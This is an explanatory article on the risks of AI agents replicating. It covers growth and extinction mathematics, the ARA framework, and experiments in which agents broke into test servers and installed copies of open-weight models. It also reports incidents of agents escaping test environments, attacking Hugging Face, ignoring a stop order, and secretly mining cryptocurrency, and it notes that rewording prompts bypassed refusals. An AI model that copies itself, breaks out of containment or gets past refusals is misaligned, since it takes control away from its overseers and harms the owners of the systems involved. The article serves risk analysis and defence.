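# Risks from AI agents spreading through markets and replicating across space and time

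## What does it mean for an AI agent to spread?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model connected to tools, so it can take actions over many steps as well as answer questions. Current agents write and run programs, browse the web, send email and spend money if someone gives them the means. An agent is also software, so it can exist in any number of copies. An agent that can operate a computer may be able to make those copies without help, and researchers have tested for that ability since at least 2023. Newspapers began covering the subject in 2026, after agents being tested at several AI companies entered outside computers without authorisation.

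"Spread" can mean different things. An agent might install itself on a stolen server. A business might run ten thousand copies of an agent because they save it money. A single agent might come to manage a company's accounts without being copied. These cases differ in what limits growth and who could stop it, so an argument that works for one often fails for another.

### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is its model, and what the model has learned is stored in a very large file of numbers called the weights. Any machine that runs the model needs that file. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference.

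A model alone only turns text into more text. For it to act, other software has to send it a goal and a list of available actions, read the action it writes in reply, carry out that action on a real computer, add the result to the text the model sees next, and repeat. This software, together with its instructions and memory files, is the harness. For example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which describes Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Older work uses "scaffold" or "scaffolding" for much the same thing. Some authors still reserve that word for what they assemble before the model starts, but, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, harnesses keep rebuilding those contents while the agent runs, so the distinction is hard to maintain.

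Many agents run without a local copy of their model's weights. The harness runs on one computer and sends requests over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own machines. Such an agent is easy to copy because it consists of some code, some text and a password or access key, but every copy stops working if the company closes the account. Open-weight models remove that dependence because anyone can download the weights, and the maker cannot recall them. The self-improving agents in *SIA* (2026) ran on an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the researchers could change the weights as well as the harness.

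### Why copying is cheap and running is not

The weights of gpt-oss-120b are roughly 120 billion numbers. At one byte per number, they make a 120-gigabyte file, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection transfers in about sixteen minutes. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and the next copy takes no longer to transfer than the first.

Running the model requires keeping its weights in the memory of specialised chips for as long as the agent works, and every word of output uses chip time and electricity. Copies can save some hardware by sharing a server, but a thousand busy copies still need far more than one. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that reportedly costs about one dollar an hour to run in certain configurations. Even at that price, a thousand copies would cost $24,000 a day. Besides inference, the paper lists an independent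 agent's other expenses as outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. The largest open-weight models cost more to run, and getting one to work on rented machines takes some engineering skill.

Computing power is therefore the scarce resource. A population of agents can grow only as fast as people, or the agents themselves, can find computers to run more copies.

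### Four routes of growth

There are four ways to find them.

- An agent can copy itself onto machines without their owners' permission. For example, it breaks into a badly protected server, installs an open-weight model and its own harness there, and starts the copy.
- It can buy computing power with money it has earned. For example, it sells programming work online, takes payment in cryptocurrency and rents a second server for a second copy.
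- People can copy or adopt it because doing so pays. OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer, won users rapidly after its release in November 2025 because they found it useful, as Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes.
- Agents could direct machines that build more machines. For example, they run a factory whose robots make further robots, chips and power supplies, and new agents run on those chips.

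The third route is in daily use. Qu and colleagues think the second is possible in the near term, although they concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions is limited. The fourth exists only in design studies of self-replicating factories and space probes.

Qu and colleagues also distinguish reproduction from scaling, which matters for the first two routes. A company scales an agent when it starts more instances to get through more work. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were an example of scaling. *AI agents are going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that they were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation set up by OpenAI. Reproduction requires each new copy to be able to earn, adapt and make further copies on its own. An agent and all the copies descended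 from it form a lineage, which can survive the loss of any one member, so shutting down a server that runs one instance may do very little to stop the lineage.

### Copies and influence

The number of copies is one measure of an AI agent's growth. Another is its influence, which includes the money it controls, the decisions people leave to it, and how much they depend on it. The two often grow together, since working copies can earn money to rent servers for more copies, but either can grow without the other.

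A researcher can start a thousand copies of an agent in a sealed test environment, where they own nothing and stop as soon as someone turns off the machine. Despite their number, the copies have almost no influence on the world.

An agent can do damage without replicating. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had a single installation of OpenClaw, which began deleting her email in bulk. She ordered it to stop by instant message, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The agent could do this damage because she had given it access to her inbox, and Krebs on Security notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has access to everything.

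An agent can also gain resources without copying itself. In a March 2026 commentary for Fortune, David Krueger, the founder of the organisation Evitable, cites a Chinese agent that secretly diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which turns that power directly into money.

Dependence on an agent is harder to notice than copying because it can grow while the number of copies stays the same. Suppose a firm has one AI purchasing agent and lets it approve larger orders each quarter. After two years there is still one agent, but it now decides most of what the firm buys, and the staff who used to do so may have left. The firm could delete the agent in a minute, but it would still have to replace any staff who had left. Even an accurate count of copies can therefore miss the changes that are hardest to undo.

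### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata

The theory of self-reproducing machines predates AI agents by several decades. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how complex a machine must be before it can reproduce and give rise to descendants more complex than itself, as living things have done. He answered with a design for such a machine inside a cellular automaton. His automaton was a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, and every cell updated at each step by the same rule, depending on its neighbours. He lectured on this work at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks completed von Neumann's book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, after his death, and it was published in 1966.

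If a machine builds its offspring from a description, the offspring needs a description too in order to reproduce, but a description cannot contain a full copy of itself. Von Neumann's design solved this by using the description twice. One part of the machine, the universal constructor, reads it as instructions and builds the new machine. A separate copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it and places the duplicate in the offspring, which can reproduce in the same way.

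The second use also makes evolution possible. If an error gets into the description and the resulting machine still works, its offspring inherit the error, and variants that copy themselves more successfully become more common. Von Neumann's automaton was too fragile to evolve much, since most changes broke it. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it to pass it on.

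An agent's files fit the scheme fairly well. A computer can run the weights and harness, which puts the agent to work, or copy them as plain data without interpreting them. Any edit to the harness's instructions is copied too. The main difference is that von Neumann's machine had to carry its own constructor, while an agent can use any suitable computer as its constructor. The first full implementation of von Neumann's machine, which Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published in 1995, needs about 63 billion steps to make one copy. An agent, like a computer virus, reproduces with hardware and software already in place, so on any of the first three routes it depends on people who go on making chips and generating electricity.

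### The 2023 ARC Evals report

The present vocabulary comes from the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, known as ARC Evals and since renamed METR. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

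1. make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
2. use money or other resources to obtain more computing power;
3. install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The team deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights had already been stolen or leaked. In that case the agent has nothing to escape from, and whoever holds the weights can train it further for harmful ends. Their deeper concern was that ARA makes a system's abilities hard to bound. A developer can test what one model does in an afternoon, but it is much harder to predict what thousands or millions of copies might do over years if they can spend their earnings on more copies, faster hardware and further training.

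To find out how far away this was, the team built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. They chose tasks they thought were easier than ARA itself, so an agent capable of ARA should pass most or all of them. A person supervised every run, checked actions that could affect the outside world and sometimes simulated their results. When a model refused a task on ethical grounds, the supervisor edited out the refusal because the team was measuring ability, not willingness.

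ARC's agents completed only the easiest tasks. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, in which a programmer repeated much of the experiment with a home-made GPT-4 agent, gives enough detail to identify them. The only tasks ARC's agents finished were finding a password in a set of files, listing the BBC's most-read articles, looking up a fact on Wikipedia and placing a phone call through an online service. One agent got partway through installing an open-weight model on a rented server. None managed to set up a Bitcoin wallet, but the programmer's agent did, which slightly supports ARC's warning that a different harness could get more out of the same model.

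Some of the failures were basic mistakes. In a phishing test on a student who had agreed to play the victim, the agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing login page and then got stuck clicking the wrong thing on a web host's site. Another agent had to make sure that its harness would restart after a crash. It guessed the wrong location for the program and then issued a command that would have shut the agent down outside the simulation.

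Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were "far from capable of ARA", but said explicitly that this was weak evidence about the next generation. The release version of GPT-4 had already completed three more tasks than a pre-release version, even though OpenAI's additional training had aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness, not replication. Their caution was justified, and the four-part definition has lasted much better than the result. By 2026, as Qu and colleagues recount, agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler with minimal human guidance, and researchers had moved on to testing self-copying directly.

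### What has happened so far

News coverage now uses "rogue AI" for very different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types. An agent breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and breaks out when it gets past the restrictions of the environment meant to contain it. In a full escape, an agent would run somewhere beyond its developer's control. In insider infiltration, it would subvert the organisation in which it works. In October 2026, Sourbut counted the first two as having happened and the other two as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

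The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did both of the first two, breaking out and breaking in. An agent can also break in without breaking out. Google, Meta and Anthropic had models enter real systems without authorisation during tests, and Tom's Guide reports that these companies traced the incidents to misconfigured test environments with a live internet connection, so those models had no barrier to get past. Neither type amounts to replication. Before it could take the first of the four routes, an agent that has entered a server would still have to install a working copy there and keep it running once the owners respond.

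Insider infiltration is harder to classify. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. If he is right, it is too strong to call insider infiltration hypothetical. But this was a spoken remark at a conference, and OpenAI had detected suspicious internal activity on July 19, within days of the attack. An agent that held such a position unnoticed for months would be much more serious, and it could gain a great deal of influence there without copying itself.

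All four of Sourbut's types involve an agent acting without permission. The spread of OpenClaw fits none of them, because its users installed it themselves and chose what it could access.

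## What decides whether a population of copies grows or dies out?

On any of the four routes, a lineage grows when it makes new copies faster than it loses existing ones. The mathematics for this comes mostly from the study of epidemics. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, dates its use on computer viruses to 1991. Researchers later applied it to worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine without human help.

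### The growth equation

Let s be the spawn rate, the average number of new working copies that one copy makes per day. Let r be the removal rate, the chance per day that a given copy disappears because someone shuts it down, its server fails or its money runs out. A copy counts only if it can make further copies.

N copies make sN new ones a day on average and lose rN, so the population changes by (s − r)N per day. Because the change is proportional to the population itself, the expected number of copies follows an exponential curve:

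N(t) = N(0) × e^((s − r)t)

The population grows if s, the rate at which copies spawn new ones, is larger than r, the rate at which copies are removed, and shrinks if it is smaller. Qu and colleagues give s > r as the condition for a lineage to persist. For an agent that rents its servers, r also has to include copies that go bankrupt, whether or not anyone is looking for them.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach the same equation by splitting the spawn rate into the time an attempt takes, its chance of success and the number of copies a success adds. If each attempt takes a day and each success adds two copies, a spawn rate of 0.3 means that only 15% of attempts succeed. If r is 0.1, the population grows whenever more than 5% of attempts succeed, so an agent that fails at most of its attempts to copy itself can still multiply if its copies last long enough.

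If s = 0.3 and r = 0.1 per day, which are illustrative numbers, the population doubles about every 3.5 days and one copy becomes about 400 in 30 days. If defenders then respond and r rises to 0.35, losses exceed additions by only 0.05 per copy per day, so the expected number takes another 120 days to fall back to one. Because the copies keep spawning during the decline, clearing those 400 takes about 2,800 removals.

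In this example, each day of delay adds four days of clearing up:

| Day on which r rises to 0.35 | Copies by then | Further days until one copy is left | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40 | 45 |
| 20 | 55 | 80 | 375 |
| 30 | 403 | 120 | 2,800 |
| 40 | 2,981 | 160 | 21,000 |

A stronger response would help a lot. At r = 0.5, the 403 copies would be down to one in 30 days.

The ratio s/r is the reproduction number, the average number of working copies that one copy makes before it disappears. A copy that makes 0.3 copies a day and lasts ten days on average (r = 0.1) has a reproduction number of three. After the response, the number is 0.86. A population grows if this number is above one, but how fast it grows depends on the difference between s and r. With s = 0.003 and r = 0.001, the reproduction number is also three, but the population would take almost a year to double.

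In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi proposed containing worms by limiting the total number of addresses each machine can contact. Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001, tried internet addresses at random, and roughly one in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. If no infected machine can contact more than about 12,000 addresses, each infects at most one other on average, and the worm dies out however fast it scans. With a limit of 10,000, their model gives a 99% chance that the worm infects fewer than 360 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. By the same reasoning, a lineage of agents that copies itself slowly may still grow if nobody notices the copies, because each may last long enough to produce several more.

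Both rates are per copy, so a fixed number of takedowns a day means a lower removal rate in a larger population. Suppose investigators can take down 20 copies a day, however many there are, and copies disappear in no other way. At s = 0.3, a population of 60 makes 18 new copies a day and shrinks, while a population of 70 makes 21 and grows. A takedown effort of fixed size therefore works only up to a certain population, here about 67.

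### Chance extinction

The equation gives an average, which is a poor guide when there are only a few copies, since one server failure may end the whole lineage. The standard way to include chance is the birth–death process, in which each copy spawns new copies at rate s and disappears at rate r, independently of the others.

Let x be the probability that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability r/(s + r), or spawning, with probability s/(s + r). After spawning there are two copies, and the descendants of both must die out, which has probability x². So

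x = r/(s + r) + x² × s/(s + r)

This equation has two solutions, 1 and r/s. If s is larger than r, the probability of extinction is r/s. Otherwise extinction is certain. For n independent copies, the probabilities multiply to give (r/s)^n, the result in *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015).

With s = 0.3 and r = 0.1, a lineage that starts from a single copy has a one in three chance of dying out, even though its reproduction number is three. About nine-tenths of the lineages that die out do so in the first ten days, according to the formula for extinction by a given date in *Population models at stochastic times* (2014). If the lineage starts from ten copies, its chance of dying out is about 1 in 60,000.

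The average of 400 copies on day 30 therefore includes the third of lineages that have already died out. The surviving lineages average about 600 copies, but one in ten has fewer than 65 and one in ten has more than about 1,400. Moore and colleagues found similar variation when they simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but a defender would have to plan for 80% to cover 95 outbreaks in 100.

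This makes early failures hard to interpret. If an agent with these rates escaped as a single copy on three separate occasions, there would be about a 1 in 27 chance that all three lineages died out. Someone who saw that happen might wrongly conclude that the agent could not sustain itself.

Chance also affects when a clean-up ends. After r rises to 0.35, there is a 50% chance that all 400 copies are gone within about 90 days, and a 95% chance that they are gone within about 140 days.

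### When copies fail together

The formula (r/s)^n multiplies the copies' chances together, which is valid only if they succeed and fail independently. It doesn't hold if all the copies depend on one account, wallet or supplier. The rates can vary over time, as they do in *Multiscale Modelling of Birth-Death Processes* (2026), which still multiplies the chances of separate lineages.

Suppose the ten copies pay for their servers from one account, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone closes it, which stops every copy at once. The account has a 63% chance of closing within 100 days, and if the copies never move off it, they are certain to die out eventually. Under the assumption of independence, the chance of extinction was 1 in 60,000. A forecast of the average would miss nearly all of this difference, because the expected number of copies still grows at 0.19 a day, compared with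 0.20 before.

How a developer arranges an agent's money can therefore matter more than how fast the agent spawns copies. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all copies share a wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can stop the lineage by withdrawing the funds. In another, each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to come earlier because developers can profit from them. In a third, mixed arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet for its running costs and passes on part of its surplus, so the developer profits but can't cut off the copies' working funds.

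By contrast, the experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) had no single point of failure in its isolated test network. Individual attempts often failed, but other replicas could keep trying. Copies in such a lineage may still share a less obvious weakness, such as a flaw in their harness or dependence on one cloud company for most of their servers.

### Limits to growth

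Exponential growth cannot last, because there are only so many machines to break into or paying jobs to do. Suppose there is room for K copies. As places fill up, more attempts to spawn fail for want of a free one, and the spawn rate becomes s(1 − N/K). The population then follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, and levels off where spawning and removal balance:

N = K(1 − r/s)

Ecologists call this level the carrying capacity. With room for 10,000 copies, s = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the level is about 6,700. Doubling r to 0.2 would halve it, and at r = 0.3 or more the population would die out. So removing copies makes a lineage smaller even when the effort is too weak to eliminate it.

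The carrying capacity barely slows growth at first. On day 30 this population has about 380 copies, compared with 403 if there were no limit. It reaches half its carrying capacity on day 44 and nine-tenths on day 55. A month of data would fit either curve, so an observer could not tell from it whether growth will stop at thousands of copies or at millions.

*Internet Quarantine* uses a version of this curve without removal, which suits a worm that spreads faster than defenders can repair machines. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, but it took sixteen days for most machines to get the repair. *AgentWorm* (2026) adds removal and applies the curve to a self-propagating attack among 40,000 installations of OpenClaw. The attack spreads between agents that are already running, and the number of agents stays the same. Each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, and 84%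 of attacks succeed against one highly compliant model, so early on each infected agent infects about four more per cycle. The number of infected agents is close to its maximum after seven or eight cycles. *AgentWorm* says that any reproduction number above one guarantees an outbreak, which is true of its smooth curves, but a real outbreak starting from one agent could still die out by chance.

*Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011) proves that a population with a ceiling always dies out eventually, because some run of bad luck will remove every copy. This offers little reassurance unless the ceiling is very low, since extinction can take a long time. At the rates above, a lineage that starts from one copy lasts about eleven months on average if there is room for ten copies, and about 45 years if there is room for twenty.

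The ceiling can also change. Owners lower it when they repair machines that no agent has reached yet, and a worm model that Sellke and colleagues describe has a separate term for this. New data centres raise it, and so do models that run on cheaper hardware. Distance would also limit machines that had to cross space.

Growth also depends on competition when several lineages can occupy the same places. Suppose lineage A has s = 0.3 and r = 0.1, while lineage B spawns faster but is easier to remove, with s = 0.6 and r = 0.3. B doubles every 2.3 days and grows faster than A at first. But B needs half the places to be free to hold its numbers steady, while A needs only a third. As the places fill, B starts to shrink while A is still growing, and A eventually replaces it. The lineage with the larger difference between s and r therefore grows faster while there is plenty of room, but crowding favors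 the one with the larger ratio of s to r, which may be a slower lineage whose copies are hard to find.

### Steady arrivals and teamwork

A population can also persist when its reproduction number is below one, if new members keep arriving from outside. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent allowed to copy itself for large tasks. A small fraction of its copies start spawning outside the permitted environment, and monitors remove these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average.

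With the rates after the response, s = 0.3 and r = 0.35, each such lineage dies out. But if five new copies escape every day, the outside population settles at about 100, where the net loss of 0.05 per copy per day equals the five daily escapes. If the permitted population keeps growing, so does the number of escapes, and the outside population eventually grows at the same rate. Faster removal would make the outside population smaller, but it would persist as long as copies kept escaping.

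Lineages can also help each other. Cadotte imagines one that supplies access credentials and another that supplies computing capacity. In his example, each lineage alone shrinks by a quarter per generation, so about 1% of it is left after 15 generations. If the two start together at one unit each, their total instead grows from 2 to about 128. If both start at a quarter of a unit or less, both shrink. He chose these numbers to prove that such growth is possible, so they aren't evidence that it is likely. The example does show that testing each lineage alone can give the wrong answer.

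Crawley and Tanaka apply a similar idea to copies of one agent. If copies pool their discoveries, a larger group is more likely to succeed in a joint attempt to obtain more computers. The spawn rate then rises with the population, and there can be a critical size below which the population declines and above which it grows. In their main example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and the chance of failure falls by about 2.4% with each doubling of the group. The critical size is therefore 463, so a laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline.

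The critical size depends heavily on how much teamwork helps. The only relevant public data they found covers groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, which is a different task from adding copies. They fitted their curve to this data at five levels of reasoning effort to estimate how much teamwork helps. With everything else the same, the lowest estimate gives a critical size of about 1,800, and the highest gives about 90. They also show that if coordination becomes a bottleneck and teamwork helps too little, every population declines.

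A more doubtful assumption is that a successful attempt adds copies in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if the attempt opens a way in that every member can use separately. But a single server has room for the same number of copies whether ten agents or a thousand break into it. The model also ignores scarcity and keeps losses per copy constant, although a larger group is easier to notice. Nobody yet knows whether groups of real agents have a critical size, but the possibility is a good reason to test larger groups under containment.

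### Rates that change

So far s and r have mostly stayed fixed, apart from one response by the defenders, but in practice defenders learn from earlier takedowns. The first takedown may take weeks of investigation, and the hundredth may be automatic if the copies share a recognisable harness. The removal rate would then climb throughout the outbreak, and the clean-up would take less than the 120 days estimated above.

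The agents may also adapt, for example by moving to suppliers that respond slowly to complaints. The copies still running after a clean-up would then be the ones that the first removal method tended to miss, so r may fall just as the defenders seem to be winning. Cadotte compares this to chemotherapy that shrinks a tumour but leaves drug-tolerant cells behind.

Copies also differ in what they can do. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) handles such differences by replacing the single reproduction number with a table that lists, for each type of case, how many cases of every type it produces. The paper models unsafe behaviour passing between agents, but the method works for copies too.

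Suppose nine in ten copies run on weak hardware and make half a copy each on average, while the tenth has a large server and makes ten. The overall average, or reproduction number, is 1.45, which is high enough for the population to grow. If the new copies have the same mix of hardware, a lineage that starts from one randomly chosen copy dies out about 92% of the time, compared with 69% if every copy averaged 1.45. Defenders who could find and remove just the well-equipped copies as they appeared would bring the reproduction number below one-half.

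Copies with equal spawn rates could also differ in how dangerous they are. An idle copy on a home computer and a copy with administrator access to a cloud company each add one to N, the number of copies, but the second could do much more harm.

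## Can today's AI systems copy themselves onto other machines?

Today's AI systems can copy themselves onto another machine if it is easy to access and powerful enough to run the model. Since 2025, several research groups have seen agents install working copies of open-weight models on other machines, and some of those copies then copied themselves. The researchers controlled all the machines in these experiments, so nobody yet knows how often an agent would succeed on the open internet.

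Anthropic's researchers divide the process into five steps, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*:

1. The agent finds a target on the network.
2. It gains the right to run programs there.
3. It transfers the weights and harness.
4. It starts the model on the new machine.
5. The new copy begins the process again.

Most experiments omit or simplify at least one of these steps, so a success rate means little without a description of the test conditions.

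### Copying with access already granted

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems, most of them built on open-weight models and all using the same general-purpose harness. Each system had access to a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer, which served as the second machine. The researchers told the system to copy itself there but not how. It had to work out which files it consisted of, move them across, install any missing software, and start both the model and the agent program. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests and could keep running without the original.

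Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten attempts. Larger models succeeded more often, with the rate rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Only models that averaged more than 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded. Nobody had trained these models to copy themselves, so the skill seems to come with general competence.

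Ten attempts measure a system's success rate only roughly. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 90%, and a system with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten about a third of the time. Some of the 21 systems that failed every attempt may therefore have been capable of copying themselves.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on parts of the task and reported that the models completed only a few of those parts. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University note that the companies had published little about their harnesses, and a different harness can change the result. But the Fudan team's task was also easier in one respect, because its agents never had to find a machine, break into it or pay for it. In extra trials, the team made the last steps harder with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space on the target, and some attempts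 still succeeded.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families and is based on work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing copies on new machines and keeping those copies running for long periods. None of the five models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. AISI found that models consistently did well at obtaining computing power, for example by finding their way around a cloud company's website, but struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines. In one of the harder tasks, an agent must place copies across a network, and a copy is then tested to see whether it can do the same job.

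AISI doesn't claim that an agent able to pass every component could carry out the whole process. This caution is reasonable because an agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time, unless it can notice and repeat failed steps.

### Breaking in as well as copying

Air, Volkov and colleagues combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), published for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They note that on RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. That is a fairly low bar, since an agent with a 7% chance per try would clear it. The agents also didn't have to do the tasks in sequence.

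Each Palisade run used two containers on a server with graphics processors, the chips that run large models. One container held the agent, and the other held a website with a single planted weakness and no further defences. The agent had instructions to break into the named target and install a full working copy of a model and harness there, but it had to find the weakness itself. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

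| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Successes / runs without a refusal | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
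| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |

Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family instead. The rise in Claude's success rate from 6% to 81% therefore measures how well it can set up another developer's model on a captured machine. Opus 4.6's copies would have had the abilities of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. A lineage starting with Opus 4.6 would thus grow at Qwen's rate from the second generation onwards.

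Claude could already break into this target in May 2025, and nearly all of its later improvement was in moving the files and getting the model to run. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 of its runs and produced six copies, and Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in only 64% of runs, and half of those runs then failed when the agent was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying.

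Refusals greatly affect some of these figures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124, often on the ground that the access was unauthorised. Excluding refusals is reasonable when estimating what a determined person could do with an open-weight model, because further training can remove them, and Air and colleagues found that rewording the request often avoided them. For an unmodified model given these instructions once, the last column is the better guide.

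#### Copies that made copies

In further tests, the team used successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B to attack new targets with different weaknesses. Excluding refusals, copies on the second machine succeeded in 9% of runs and copies on the third in 6%, compared with 19% for the original. The copies gained control of their targets in at least 94% of runs, far more often than the original did, and most of their failures came during installation. Because the targets also differed at each stage, the experiment can't show whether the lower success rates came from weaker copies or harder tasks.

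In the best-known result, an AI model copied itself along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and then left it alone. It broke into the second, installed its own weights and harness, and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the team stopped it.

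One completed chain proves that such a sequence is possible but provides much less evidence about its reliability. If each copy had the one-in-three success rate from the container tests and only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 tries. In a separate test where copies had to launch the next attack themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in two of 32 runs.

#### How realistic were the targets?

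Air and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which their targets were easy to attack. Each website had one simple weakness, and a successful intruder could find login details there for the underlying machine, which is rare in practice. The targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. The agent also had the target's address.

This objection is now somewhat weaker for the break-in step. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, which harshly criticizes Anthropic's publicity, describes the company's report that a preview of its Claude Mythos model escaped its test environment and reached the internet. Air and colleagues cite the same incident as evidence that a leading model can find and exploit real weaknesses. But Mythos did not copy its weights anywhere, and the open-weight models in the Palisade test have not yet shown comparable skill.

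Hardware is a harder obstacle to overcome. Qwen3.5-122B needs about 119 gigabytes of disk space and two Nvidia H100s, processors made for data centres. The two smaller models that succeeded each ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia processor. Few servers reachable from the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think that finding a vulnerable server with them would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

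Sending 119 gigabytes from a company's server might also attract attention, as might a graphics processor that suddenly becomes busy. But the companies most likely to own suitable machines are those that work with AI, and they move large models around all the time. Some agents in the test avoided the direct transfer by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, though the researchers hadn't suggested it.

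In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, commentator Casanova-Mazet says the trajectory is what's new. That seems right for the Claude and GPT results, which rose from almost nothing to 81% and 33% in less than a year. The open-weight models also improved. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a copy, but its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. Developers have since released stronger models, so the figures in the table only show what older ones could do.

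### How many attempts does one copy take?

Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, and A the average number of attempts that a copy takes. The agent always makes at least one. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the agent is back where it started, so

A = 1 + (1 − p)A, which gives A = 1/p

Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, an average of 18 attempts per copy. Qwen3.6-27B needed three attempts per copy, and Opus 4.6 needed 1.2. A failed attempt may only slow a lineage down, but if it alerts the owners or leads them to the machine it came from, it also raises the rate at which copies are removed.

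Suppose a copy survives for L days on average and tries to copy itself once every T days, with probability p of success each time. It leaves an average of pL/T working copies. This is its reproduction number, and the population grows if it exceeds one. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. If copies lasted ten days and one attempt in three succeeded, each copy would have to attack a suitable machine more than once every 3.3 days for the population to grow. At the 6% success rate of the copies on the third machine, it would have to do so about every 15 hours.

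Installation took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent with a list of suitable machines could easily keep up that pace. Without a list, T is mostly the time spent finding suitable machines. No experiment described here measures search time, and this is the largest gap in the evidence on whether such a lineage would grow.

### A worm that thinks with captured processors

A team led from the University of Toronto dealt with the shortage of suitable machines by building a worm whose copies could share an AI model. The worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It installed the model on captured machines that had such a processor. On weaker machines it installed only the agent's other software, which sent its requests to a captured machine that could run the model.

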